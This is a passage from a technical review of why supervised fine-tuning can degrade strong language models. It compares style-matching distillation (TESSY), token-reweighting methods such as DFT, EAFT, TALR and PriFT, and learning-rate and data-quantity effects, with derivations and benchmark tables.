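The remedy that follows from the style explanation is to keep the teacher's solution but express it in the student's style. Huang and colleagues built TESSY to do this. They divide the tokens of an answer into capability tokens, such as code and numbers, which solve the task, and style tokens, such as "wait" and "but", which they treat as irrelevant to it. The training loss is then the sum of two parts:

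$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{capability}}(\theta) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{style}}(\theta)$$

The loss on capability tokens reflects what the student should learn, while the loss on style tokens mostly pushes it to change its phrasing. TESSY is designed to keep the first and make the second small by taking capability tokens from the teacher and style tokens from the student. In the runs with GPT-OSS-120B as teacher, training loss was lower on TESSY's answers than on the teacher's own.

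A program builds each training answer as follows:

1. The student drafts up to 20 tokens, given the question and the text so far. It goes first because reasoning traces usually open with a stylistic phrase.
2. A small model called a boundary predictor labels each drafted token as style or capability. The program finds the first capability token and deletes it and everything after it. This is the rollback.
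3. The program adds the remaining tokens to the answer. If it deleted anything, the teacher takes over. If the whole draft was style, the student drafts again.
4. The teacher drafts up to 20 tokens in the same way. A second boundary predictor finds the first style token, and the program deletes from there and hands back to the student. If there is no style token, the teacher continues.
5. When the reasoning ends, the student alone writes the final answer.

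The boundary predictors are fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a very small model. To make the training data, Huang and colleagues took 100,000 pieces of reasoning from each model and had the teacher mark every transitional, filler or tone-setting phrase. They instructed it to leave out deductions, code and problem-solving steps. With predictors trained on only 500 pieces, the method still raised Qwen3-8B's scores on all four programming tests.

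One of their examples is a programming problem that asks for the fewest operations needed to delete a string of letters, where each operation can delete any stretch that reads the same in both directions. Let *D*(*i*, *j*) be the fewest needed for letters *i* to *j*. Deleting letter *i* alone gives a total of 1 + *D*(*i*+1, *j*). If the same letter appears again at position *k*, another option is to delete the two together with the last stretch between them, for a total of *D*(*i*+1, *k*−1) + *D*(*k*+1, *j*). In "abcda", deleting *b*, then *c*, then "ada" takes three operations, while starting by deleting the first *a* alone takes five.

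GPT-OSS-120B found both options. Qwen3-8B, working alone, proposed formulas that gave deleting a letter a cost of zero. The table shows how TESSY would combine text from the two models. The text TESSY keeps follows the published example, and the deleted endings are illustrative.

| Who drafts | Draft | What the program keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Student | Okay, let's see. For example, if the first letter | Okay, let's see. For example, |
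| Teacher | removing letter *i* alone: *D*(*i*, *j*) = 1 + | All of it, so the teacher continues |
| Teacher | *D*(*i*+1, *j*). We can also try | *D*(*i*+1, *j*). |
| Student | Alternatively, here's an idea: *D*(*i*, *j*) could be | Alternatively, here's an idea: |
| Teacher | pair letter *i* with a later letter *k* | All of it, so the teacher continues |

The finished answer contains the teacher's correct formulas joined by the student's phrases. The teacher wrote about 78% of the tokens across the training set, yet fine-tuning on these answers improved the student.

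### Simpler ways of matching the student's style

Asking the teacher to imitate the student would be much easier. Huang and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-120B a sample of Qwen3-8B's writing and told it to answer in that style. Human readers found the two models' final answers very similar, but training on GPT-OSS-120B's responses still caused a severe drop in performance. Huang and colleagues suspect that a prompt cannot control the style of a long reasoning trace.

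Letting the teacher write only the final answer also failed. With this one change to TESSY, the trained model scored 13.58 points lower on OJBench and 12.33 points lower on LiveCodeBench-Pro than with the normal method. It scored about 7 points below the untuned model on OJBench and about 1 point below it on LiveCodeBench-Pro.

This is hard to reconcile with the LessWrong finding that training on final answers alone did less harm. But in programming, the final answer contains the code that the test grades, whereas the LessWrong students were trained on chat replies and tested on maths problems. Huang and colleagues also trained on traces and answers together, so their student may have learned to follow its own reasoning with an answer in someone else's style. The LessWrong students trained with reasoning switched off, so they never saw that combination.

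TESSY changes the length of the reasoning as well as its style. Its answers were on average 7,594 tokens shorter than those of GPT-OSS-120B, and also shorter than Qwen3-8B's own. Length matters because Qwen3-8B was limited to 40,000 tokens in the tests. Under the same limit, GPT-OSS-120B solved 10.99 percentage points fewer OJBench problems than TESSY's combined answers did, but it solved slightly more than they did when allowed 64,000 tokens. A student that learns to write as much as GPT-OSS-120B may reach the limit more often. Some of TESSY's advantage could therefore come from teaching the student to finish sooner.

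### Whether words like "wait" do real work

TESSY depends on telling style from capability, and the words it treats as style may be part of the reasoning. "Wait" often comes just before a model finds its own mistake. *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much information a model's internal state at each token contains about the correct answer. The measure was low at most tokens but jumped at up to 5% of them. The words the models tended to produce at these points were mostly "So", "Hmm", "Wait" and similar expressions. Stopping the models from writing these words markedly lowered their maths scores, while banning the same number of other tokens had little effect.

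Two other studies found that models can do without many of these words. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, banned "wait", "hmm", "but", "alternatively" and about a dozen others in QwQ-32B, Phi4-Reasoning-Plus and Qwen3-32B. On three sets of competition maths problems, the models wrote 13% to 31% less. The changes in accuracy ranged from a loss of less than 3 points to a gain of 6, and many of these changes could be chance on tests this small. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) similarly found that discouraging such words on MATH500 saved about 1,000 tokens per answer and barely changed accuracy.

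The studies' different word lists may explain some of the disagreement. "So" was among the most common words that Qian and colleagues found, but neither of the other studies had it on its list. A model that cannot write "so" or "therefore" may have trouble drawing a conclusion, whereas one that cannot write "wait" can check its work in other words. Wang and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B still identified and discarded a false solution to an equation under the ban. The studies also used different models. Most of Qian and colleagues' models had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1's answers, while Wang and colleagues chose models trained with reinforcement learning.

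Huang and colleagues acknowledge the evidence that "wait" and "hmm" play a functional role. This evidence doesn't count strongly against TESSY, which keeps such words and lets the student decide when to use them. In the string problem, after the student writes "Alternatively", the teacher has to offer a second approach. The student also usually ends the reasoning, which Huang and colleagues suggest is why TESSY's answers are so short. The student's tokens, 22% of the total, therefore help determine which ideas the teacher explores and when the reasoning stops. TESSY may work because it preserves the student's way of directing its reasoning. This is closer to the LessWrong researchers' idea of style than to the tone words that the boundary predictors look for.

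## The view that the training loss overrides what the model already knows

Unlike the style explanation, which concerns habits that run through a whole answer, this explanation concerns single tokens. Training makes its largest corrections where the model gave the reference token a low probability, whether the model was unsure or already had a good prediction of its own. A strong model has more good predictions of its own, and on this view training replaces many of them with the accidental wording of one answer. The harm then spreads because the model uses the same weights for all its predictions. The proposed remedy is token reweighting, which changes how much each token of a reference answer counts in the training loss.

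### Where the loss makes its largest corrections

At each position the network computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Raising one token's score therefore lowers the probability of all the others. For the reference token $y$, the loss at this position is then

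$$\ell = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as each score rises. The term $-z_y$ contributes −1 for the reference token and 0 for the others. The logarithm of the sum contributes $e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$ for every token, which is $p_i$. So the gradient is $p_y - 1$ for the reference token and $p_i$ for every other token.

Training moves the scores in the opposite direction to the gradient, so it raises the reference token's score in proportion to $1 - p_y$ and lowers every other token's score in proportion to that token's probability. A reference token that the model gave a probability of 0.99 gets an upward push of 0.01, while one at 0.01 gets a push of 0.99.

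*Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two reasons why a reference token may have low probability under the model. The model may be uncertain, in which case the reference answer supplies something new. Or it may confidently predict a sensible alternative, in which case the reference token may be a matter of taste or a mistake.

Suppose the model gives the reference token a probability of 0.01 in both situations:

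- At the confident position, the model puts 0.97 on a different token and 0.01 on each of two more.
- At the uncertain position, it puts 0.01 on each of 100 tokens, including the reference token.

The loss is 4.61 at both positions, and the upward push on the reference token is 0.99 at both. The downward pushes differ. At the confident position, training pushes the favoured token down by 0.97, almost as hard as it pushes the reference token up. At the uncertain position, it pushes 99 tokens down by 0.01 each. The overall size of the gradient is its norm, the square root of the sum of the squares:

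$$\sqrt{0.99^2 + 0.97^2 + 2 \times 0.01^2} \approx 1.39 \qquad\qquad \sqrt{0.99^2 + 99 \times 0.01^2} \approx 1.00$$

The correction is therefore about 40% larger at the confident position, and about half of its squared magnitude comes from undoing a single existing prediction.

### Dynamic Fine-Tuning

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, compared SFT with reinforcement learning. The rule that reinforcement learning uses to favour rewarded answers, the policy gradient, averages over the model's own choices. SFT can be written in the same form. Imagine that the model picks the next token itself and earns a reward $r$ of 1 if it picks the reference token and 0 otherwise. It picks the reference token only with probability $P_\theta(y)$, so recovering the SFT gradient requires dividing by that probability:

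$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{v \sim P_\theta}\left[\frac{1}{P_\theta(v)}\; r(v)\; \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(v)\right]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the tokens $v$ that the model might pick. The weight $1/P_\theta(v)$ is about 1 for a token at 0.99 and 100 for a token at 0.01. Wu, Zhou and colleagues consider this weight a flaw that makes training unstable and leads the model to overfit rare matches. Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT) cancels it by multiplying each token's loss by the token's probability:

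$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{sg}(p_t)\, \log p_t$$

where $p_t$ is the probability that the model currently gives to the reference token at position *t*, and sg means that the training program treats the weight as a fixed number when it calculates the gradient. This amounts to maximising the token's probability instead of its logarithm. The upward push on the reference token becomes $p_t(1 - p_t)$, which is greatest at a probability of 0.5 and close to zero for tokens the model finds very likely or very unlikely.

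The weight of 100 is offset by the gradient of the token's probability, which is small in the same proportion, so the gradient on any score never exceeds 1 in size. The case for DFT therefore depends less on preventing huge corrections than on the claim that unlikely tokens are poor training targets.

Wu, Zhou and colleagues trained several base models on 100,000 competition maths problems with worked solutions, from a public set called NuminaMath-CoT. They tested each model on five maths benchmarks, averaging over 16 attempts per question. The results for Alibaba's two maths-specialised base models, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, were:

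| Test | 1.5B, untuned | 1.5B, SFT | 1.5B, DFT | 7B, untuned | 7B, SFT | 7B, DFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 31.66 | 43.76 | 64.89 | 40.12 | 53.96 | 68.20 |
| Minerva Math | 8.51 | 13.04 | 20.94 | 14.39 | 16.66 | 30.16 |
| OlympiadBench | 15.88 | 12.63 | 27.08 | 17.12 | 18.93 | 33.83 |
| AIME24 | 4.16 | 1.87 | 6.87 | 6.68 | 2.48 | 8.56 |
| AMC23 | 19.38 | 18.75 | 38.13 | 27.96 | 26.09 | 45.00 |
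| Average | 15.92 | 18.01 | 31.58 | 21.25 | 23.62 | 37.15 |

SFT raised the larger model's score on MATH-500 by almost 14 points but lowered it on AIME24, a much harder test, from 6.68 to 2.48. An average can therefore hide a drop on the hardest problems in the same domain. AIME24 has only 30 questions, but the model attempted each one 16 times, and its correct attempts fell from about 32 to 12, which is unlikely to be sampling luck. *PriFT* (Wang, Salzmann and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment and found a similar fall, from 8.74 to 2.49. In that run DFT scored 7.93, so it prevented most of the loss but did not beat the untuned model.

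Small weights also make training steps smaller, which could explain some of the benefit. Wang, Salzmann and colleagues checked this by rescaling DFT's weights so that they averaged 1. DFT's average score on Qwen2.5-Math-7B changed little, from 35.89 to 35.77 or 37.45, depending on the rescaling method.

### How much of DFT's gain comes from the way of sampling

Wu, Zhou and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1.0, which means that the software picked each token with exactly the probability the model gave it. A lower temperature favours the most likely tokens. Over a long solution, sampling at 1.0 will occasionally pick a poor token to which the model gave a low probability, and one such error can make the answer wrong. Training that makes the model more confident reduces these errors even if the model learns no maths.

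DFT makes models more confident. Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) proved in *Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning* that if each training step reached its optimum, a token's new probability would be proportional to its old probability times its frequency in the training data. Each further step would multiply by that frequency again. Suppose two phrasings appear in the data 60% and 40% of the time and the model starts out giving them equal probability. SFT would settle on the same 60/40 split. Under DFT, the odds in favor of the more common phrasing would grow by a factor of 1.5 at each step, reaching about 58 to 1 after ten steps. In the limit, the more common phrasing would get all the probability.

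Hu, Zhou and colleagues tested models at a temperature of 0.7 and let the software choose only among the likeliest tokens that together made up 80% of the probability. The scores below are averages over the same five benchmarks:

| Model and test conditions | Untuned | SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, temperature 1.0 (Wu, Zhou and colleagues) | 21.25 | 23.62 | 37.15 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, temperature 0.7 (Hu, Zhou and colleagues) | 33.72 | 33.86 | 35.93 |
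| Qwen3-8B-Base, temperature 1.0 (Wang, Salzmann and colleagues) | 29.87 | 23.22 | 36.36 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, temperature 0.7 (Hu, Zhou and colleagues) | 42.69 | 36.41 | 42.14 |

The untuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained more than 12 points from the change of test conditions alone, and DFT's advantage over it shrank from 15.9 points to 2.2. The tuned models are harder to compare, because the runs at temperature 0.7 used 10,000 training examples instead of 100,000, and a lower learning rate. Even so, it looks like a lower temperature alone would have provided much of DFT's reported gain over the untuned model.

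The Qwen3-8B-Base results are more useful here because they show a clear in-domain drop. SFT on 10,000 maths problems lowered the model's maths average by 6.3 points, and DFT did little more than cancel that drop. On Minerva Math, a set of quantitative science problems, DFT recovered only about one point. The untuned model scored 31.85, the SFT model 21.92 and the DFT model 22.93.

The extra confidence also has a drawback. Wang, Salzmann and colleagues found that DFT raised Qwen3-8B-Base's average score but lowered the share of problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts from 66.40% to 57.41%. They attribute the drop to a feedback loop, because DFT takes its token weights from the model it is training. A token that starts out likely gets a larger weight, which makes it likelier and increases its weight further. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) also reports that DFT makes the model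 drift away from the original, and its method adds a penalty that keeps the model's predictions close to where they began. Wang, Salzmann and colleagues' method, PriFT, instead uses fixed weights computed from the untuned model.

### Confident conflicts and Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning

DFT gives the same weight to the confident and the uncertain position in the example above, because the weight depends only on the reference token's probability. Diao and colleagues argue that entropy is needed to tell them apart. They call a reference token a confident conflict if both its probability and the entropy of the model's prediction are low. They illustrate this with a model that strongly predicts "ball" where the reference answer has "truncated icosahedron".

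Plotting the tokens of reference answers by probability and entropy revealed a cluster of confident conflicts. The model's own answers contained hardly any, since a model seldom generates a token to which it assigns a very low probability. The conflicts were mostly proper names such as "Jayden", rare technical terms and noise. High-entropy tokens were more often words such as "depends" and "reconstruct", where the reasoning could go several ways.

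To test whether the conflicts cause damage, Diao and colleagues excluded from the training loss every token that ranked in the bottom 15% for both probability and entropy. The decline in general ability that SFT had caused almost disappeared. The scores that recovered were on general benchmarks, so this is evidence about forgetting.

Their method, Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning (EAFT), replaces the cut-off with a gradual weight:

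$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{EAFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \tilde{H}_t \, \log P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}), \qquad \tilde{H}_t = \frac{H_t^{\text{top-20}}}{\ln 20}$$

$H_t^{\text{top-20}}$ is the entropy of the model's prediction over its 20 most likely tokens. Dividing it by ln 20, its maximum, gives a weight between 0 and 1. The weight doesn't depend on which token the reference answer contains, so it also shrinks the loss on tokens that the model confidently gets right. This has little effect, since SFT makes almost no correction on those tokens.

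Lin and colleagues found that a smaller learning rate limits forgetting. They also proposed Token-Adaptive Loss Reweighting (TALR), which weights each token's loss by $p_t^{1/\tau}$, with a minimum of 0.01, where $p_t$ is the probability the model assigns to the token. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives $\tau$ as the median of the answers' average losses in the current batch. If that median is 0.5, a token with probability 0.01 would get a weight of 0.0001, so the minimum raises it to 0.01.

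For the two positions in the example, the methods give these weights and gradient norms:

| Method | Weight, confident position | Weight, uncertain position | Norm, confident position | Norm, uncertain position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 1 | 1 | 1.39 | 1.00 |
| DFT | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.014 | 0.010 |
| TALR | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.014 | 0.010 |
| EAFT | 0.056 | 1 | 0.078 | 1.00 |

The EAFT weight of 1 assumes the 20 probabilities are rescaled to add up to one. DFT and TALR give almost no weight to the reference token at both positions, including the one where the model was highly uncertain about the next token. EAFT applies the full correction at the uncertain position and reduces it by 94% at the confident one.

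### What reweighting does to a strong model

Diao and colleagues trained three instruct models on 19,000 maths problems, with answers written by Alibaba's large Qwen3-235B and checked for correctness. The strongest student, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, could already solve more than half the questions on two AIME competition tests and 94% of those on GSM8K, a school maths test. The general average in the table covers MMLU, IFEval and a Chinese test of pronoun resolution. Besides DFT and TALR, the comparison included SFT with a KL penalty, which grows as the model's predictions move away from the untuned model's, and FLOW, which gives less weight to whole examples that seem likely to cause forgetting.

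| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | AIME24 | AIME25 | GSM8K | Maths average | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 63.3 | 47.4 | 94.3 | 68.3 | 81.1 |
| SFT | 63.3 | 50.0 | 94.8 | 69.4 | 76.5 |
| SFT with KL penalty | 63.3 | 50.0 | 93.6 | 69.0 | 79.6 |
| FLOW | 66.7 | 46.7 | 94.3 | 69.2 | 79.1 |
| DFT | 56.7 | 40.0 | 93.9 | 63.5 | 78.1 |
| TALR | 50.0 | 50.0 | 93.3 | 64.4 | 76.2 |
| EAFT | 60.0 | 53.3 | 94.5 | 69.3 | 80.1 |

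The other two students, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and Zhipu AI's GLM4-9B, started far lower in maths:

| Method | Qwen2.5-32B, maths | Qwen2.5-32B, general | GLM4-9B, maths | GLM4-9B, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 43.8 | 84.8 | 34.5 | 76.6 |
| SFT | 66.5 | 81.6 | 40.1 | 70.6 |
| SFT with KL penalty | 53.6 | 80.9 | 36.7 | 70.5 |
| FLOW | 65.4 | 82.4 | 40.4 | 71.4 |
| DFT | 55.3 | 80.7 | 36.4 | 68.2 |
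| TALR | 59.5 | 79.9 | 40.0 | 71.5 |
| EAFT | 65.5 | 83.7 | 39.4 | 72.7 |

DFT and TALR raised the maths scores of both weaker students, but by no more than plain SFT did. They lowered the strongest student's maths average by 4.8 and 3.9 points, whereas plain SFT did not lower it. They can hurt a strong model, probably because it already handles the easy tokens and still has to learn the unlikely ones, which DFT and TALR nearly remove from the loss.

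These drops are only suggestive. Each AIME test has 30 questions, so one question is worth 3.3 points, and the standard error of the maths average is about 4 points. Diao and colleagues also trained for ten epochs and kept the version of each model with the best average across all the test benchmarks. This inflates every method's scores and could hide an in-domain drop that appeared early or late in training.

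EAFT beat plain SFT almost entirely on the general scores. On maths the two were roughly equal for all three students. They were also roughly equal when Diao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking on medicine, where the untuned model scored 72.6, SFT 73.6 and EAFT 73.7. SFT caused no in-domain drop on average in any of these experiments, so the results can't show whether EAFT would prevent one.

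Wang, Salzmann and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct for one epoch on about 35,000 Python problems. They tested it on two LiveCodeBench sets and on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which contain short Python tasks. They used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token.

| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Untuned | SFT | DFT | TALR | EAFT | Anchored SFT | PriFT (weight = untuned model's probability) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
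| HumanEval+ | 82.93 | 68.29 | 60.37 | 60.98 | 68.29 | 70.73 | 76.83 |
| MBPP+ | 65.61 | 63.23 | 60.85 | 65.34 | 63.76 | 64.29 | 67.99 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 30.45 | 22.39 | 24.32 | 25.00 | 23.86 | 28.64 | 39.32 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 28.34 | 21.52 | 23.22 | 23.60 | 23.13 | 26.73 | 36.87 |
| Average | 51.83 | 43.86 | 42.19 | 43.73 | 44.76 | 47.60 | 55.25 |

Here SFT did cause a large in-domain drop. On the 164 problems of HumanEval+, the untuned model solved 136, the SFT model 112 and the DFT model 99. EAFT's average was within a point of plain SFT's. The same happened in maths, where Wang, Salzmann and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on NuminaMath-CoT: the untuned model averaged 29.87, the SFT model 23.22 and the EAFT model 23.58. If confident conflicts were the main cause of these drops, EAFT should have recovered more.

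PriFT did much better, which supports a broader version of the argument. Throughout training, it gives little weight to anything that was unlikely under the untuned model. It still left the model 6 points below its starting score on HumanEval+, the test on which the untuned model was strongest. Part of its gain on LiveCodeBench may come from teaching the model to write shorter answers, since the tests there cut answers off at 2,000 tokens. The comparison also comes from PriFT's developers, who had more reason to tune their own method than the competing ones.

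Base models respond differently, even in code. Hu, Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, a small base model for programming, on 10,000 coding examples and also picked the likeliest token at each step. SFT lowered its average from 52.08 to 49.03, and TALR raised it to 59.00. TALR's benefit can't come from avoiding unlucky picks, because there was no random sampling. The training data differed from that of Wang, Salzmann and colleagues, so model strength isn't the only difference from the Qwen3-4B-Instruct experiment, but the contrast agrees with the maths results.

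### When an unlikely token is worth learning

The best direct evidence that unlikely tokens do harm inside the trained domain comes from Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*. They kept the ordinary SFT loss but dropped every token the model gave a probability below 0.2. On AIME24, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 6.04 untuned, 2.70 after plain SFT and 8.76 with the unlikely tokens dropped. Its average over the five maths benchmarks was 20.23 untuned, 22.67 after plain SFT and 38.16 with those tokens dropped. On the 1.5B version, they traced most of the weakness of plain SFT to the least likely 10% of tokens. Their untuned scores are close to those of Wu, Zhou and colleagues, so they probably sampled similarly, and some of the gain may again come from the model's greater confidence.

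The result reverses on unfamiliar material, where plain SFT does better than DFT. Li, Qiu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on puzzles about words drawn in large letters made of keyboard characters, which it had probably never seen. The model gave the reference tokens an average probability of about 0.01. It solved 35.2% of new puzzles after plain SFT and none after training with an objective equivalent to DFT. The two objectives gave similar scores on medical questions, which were of intermediate familiarity, with an average probability of about 0.5. Wu, Zhou and colleagues also found that SFT did better on factual questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. SFT raised the score from 31.24% to 36.62%, while DFT lowered it to 30.14%.

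Li, Qiu and colleagues conclude that ignoring unlikely tokens helps a strong model and hurts a weak one. But they measure strength by the average probability that the model gives to the training answers. Llama-3.1-8B counts as strong at maths by this measure, with an average probability of 0.76, although it scored below 1% on their maths tests before training. Their finding is better read as being about whether the training text is familiar to the model. It therefore doesn't conflict with the finding that DFT made Qwen3-4B-Instruct worse, because that model was strong in the sense that it solved the problems.

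Even in a familiar domain, a few unlikely tokens may contain most of what a model can learn from a reference answer. If a solution depends on one unexpected substitution, the model will give the token that introduces it a low probability, much as it would a typing error. *InfoSFT* (2026) argues that a token should count for more if an expert would probably write it and the model probably wouldn't, since it marks something the model has yet to learn. But a training set usually contains one answer per question, which isn't enough to tell how likely an expert would be to write each token. *Which Tokens Should SFT Actually Learn?* (2026) gives the most weight to tokens between those the model has mastered and those it finds very unlikely.

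Wang, Salzmann and colleagues directly tested how useful unlikely tokens are for training, though on a weak model. They trained Llama-2-7B on 10,000 medical exam questions, using only half of the tokens in each run, and chose each half according to the untuned model's predictions. They then averaged the scores on three medical tests.

| Tokens used in training | Average medical score |
|---|---|
| None (untuned) | 31.40 |
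| All (SFT) | 33.37 |
| The likelier half | 30.59 |
| The less likely half | 35.68 |
| The half with higher entropy | 33.91 |
| The half with lower entropy | 27.37 |

The model learned more from the less likely half of the tokens than from the full answers, which counts against the general claim that unlikely tokens are noise. The entropy results fit EAFT better, since training only where the model was already confident pushed its score 4 points below the untuned model's. Together, these results suggest that the most useful tokens are unlikely ones at positions where the model is uncertain. DFT discards these tokens, while EAFT keeps them.

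However, when Diao and colleagues dropped the 15% of tokens with the lowest entropy altogether, Qwen3-4B-Instruct's maths average was 65.6, against 69.3 with EAFT's gradual weights and 68.3 untuned. They concluded that confident conflicts carry information the model needs to adapt. They also warn that EAFT protects a model's confident errors along with its knowledge, so it is unsuitable for correcting a false belief. This limitation matters least for in-domain drops in strong models, because most of their confident predictions are right. But the evidence for EAFT is also weakest there, since it barely reduced the drop in either case where SFT caused a large one.

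## The view that the model is trained too hard on too little

Another explanation attributes the damage more to how far training moves the weights overall than to particular tokens. That distance depends mainly on the learning rate and the number of steps. The number of steps is the number of examples times the number of epochs, divided by the batch size, which is the number of examples processed before each weight update. A small, narrow training set may add to the harm through overfitting. If this explanation is right, training on the same answers with a lower learning rate or fewer steps should do less damage.

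### Smaller steps

Lin and colleagues trained three small models on MedCalc, a set of about 10,000 patient notes, each with a question that calls for a clinical calculation. They compared two learning rates, 0.000001 and 0.000005. They kept the version of each model that did best on MedCalc and then measured its general ability as the average of its scores on IFEval, GSM8K and HumanEval.

| Model | MedCalc, smaller rate | MedCalc, larger rate | General, smaller rate | General, larger rate |
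|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.47 | 54.59 | 62.02 | 33.37 |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.84 | 57.82 | 78.37 | 54.25 |
| Gemma3-4B | 55.87 | 55.07 | 67.34 | 26.55 |
| Average | 53.39 | 55.83 | 69.24 | 38.05 |

The larger learning rate raised the MedCalc score by 2.4 points and lowered general ability by 31 points. Lin and colleagues note that many reports of severe forgetting came from rates of 0.000005 or higher. Their own result is also about forgetting. They chose MedCalc because existing models do badly on it, and a model that starts weak in a domain has little ability to lose there.

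Their theory starts from the fact that a model that predicts a text well can also compress it, because likely tokens need fewer bits to store. If training makes general text harder to compress, the model has lost some of its general ability. For a fixed improvement Δ on the reference answers, they prove a limit on that loss:

$$\text{general loss} \le k_1 \Delta + k_2 \Delta^2 \lambda$$

Here λ is the effective size of each training step, and *k*₁ and *k*₂ are constants that depend on the model and the data. If the first term is 2 and the second is 10λ, steps of size 0.5 give a limit of 7 and steps of size 0.1 give a limit of 3, but no step size brings it below 2. This fits Lin and colleagues' finding that a small learning rate does not always remove the forgetting entirely. Both constants grow with the size of the corrections on unlikely tokens, which led them to propose TALR.

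A second theorem shows that the largest step that keeps the general loss within a given tolerance is proportional to 1/√*s*, where *s* is the number of unlikely tokens per example, so a quarter as many unlikely tokens allows steps twice as large. This fits an experiment in matching shop products to search queries. Models trained on the correct labels alone did about as well at the larger learning rate as at the smaller one, while models trained on written reasoning did better at the smaller rate. The theory assumes that training improves the model on the reference answers, so it doesn't explain how a model can get worse at the task itself.

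A small learning rate works less well when the material is new. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3-4B facts about invented authors. Ordinary SFT raised its score on held-out questions from 53.5% to 83.5%, but SFT at a small rate reached only 65.8%. They proved that forgetting in one step is limited mainly by the learning rate times the square root of the current loss. Their method, FINCH, divides the learning rate by that square root, so a batch with a loss of 4 gets half the rate of a batch with a loss of 1, and a batch with a loss of 0.25 gets twice the rate, up to a cap. FINCH reached 83.3% on the new facts with no average decline in general ability.

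This is also evidence about forgetting, on tasks the models did badly at before training. There is more reason to use a small learning rate when the model already knows the domain, because it has less to learn.

Forgetting general skills can also make a model worse in the trained domain, when tasks there need those skills. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, a model's rate of correct maths answers rose from 40.6% to 65.0%, but it stopped obeying instructions about answer format. On a test that also required the right format, many of its correct answers would count as failures.

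### More examples, lower scores

Ye and colleagues used factual questions to study the effect of data quantity. They measured how often each untuned model correctly completed sentences about each fact, using many different wordings and ten attempts per wording. They sorted the facts into five groups, from those the model never got right to those it got right more than three quarters of the time. They then trained models from the LLaMA-2 and LLaMA-3 families on between 60 and 1,920 facts from a single group, or on the whole group. Each run lasted one epoch with a batch size of 8, so 240 examples took 30 steps and 1,920 took 240 steps.

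Scores rose with more training examples, up to 240, whichever group the facts came from. Beyond 240, they often fell, and training on a whole group gave nearly the lowest scores. LLaMA-3-8B scored 8.86 points lower after training on 1,920 facts it had never got right than after training on 240 such facts.

The largest reported fall, 13.69 points, seems to mix two kinds of data. The published scores are consistent if it compares training on 1,920 facts the model had never got right with training on 240 facts it had got right between a quarter and half of the time. On that reading, increasing the partly known facts from 240 to 1,920 lowered the score by only about 1.6 points, from 59.2 to 57.5. The kind of fact therefore mattered more than the number. After 1,920 examples, LLaMA-3-8B scored from 45.47 to 57.53 depending on the kind of fact, although every run had the same number of steps and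 the same learning rate.

These drops are in-domain, but they are measured only against the model trained on 240 examples. One result suggests a drop below the untuned model. Before training, LLaMA-3-70B completed each of its best-known test facts correctly more than 75% of the time. After training on 1,920 facts it had never got right, it answered 72.08% of questions about those test facts correctly, compared with 89.83% after training on 1,920 well-known facts. The comparison with the untuned model is rough because that model completed sentences, while the tuned models answered questions.

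Ye and colleagues also measured how far the tuned models' predictions had moved from the untuned models'. As the training set grew, the difference first shrank and then rose sharply, especially with poorly known facts, and accuracy fell as it rose. They then reset the weights that had changed most to their original values. Undoing up to 90% of the changes did not lower the score on the questions, and in some cases raised it by more than 10%.

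### Moving part of the way back

If training moves the weights too far, moving them part of the way back should help. Hao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Overadaptation in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested this by averaging the weights of the untuned and tuned models:

$$\theta_{\text{blend}} = (1-\tau)\,\theta_{\text{untuned}} + \tau\,\theta_{\text{tuned}}$$

The blend is the untuned model at τ = 0 and the tuned model at τ = 1. The experiments tuned three base models on Dolly, a varied set of instructions with answers, and tested them on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades the replies to 80 open-ended questions from 1 to 10. With Llama-3-8B, extra epochs quickly lowered the score. Training was therefore stopped early, and some runs also penalized large weights.

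| Model | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned with penalty | With penalty, then blended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 5.68 | 5.84 | 5.96 |
| Qwen2-7B | 6.57 | 6.81 | 7.10 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.52 | 6.59 | 6.83 |

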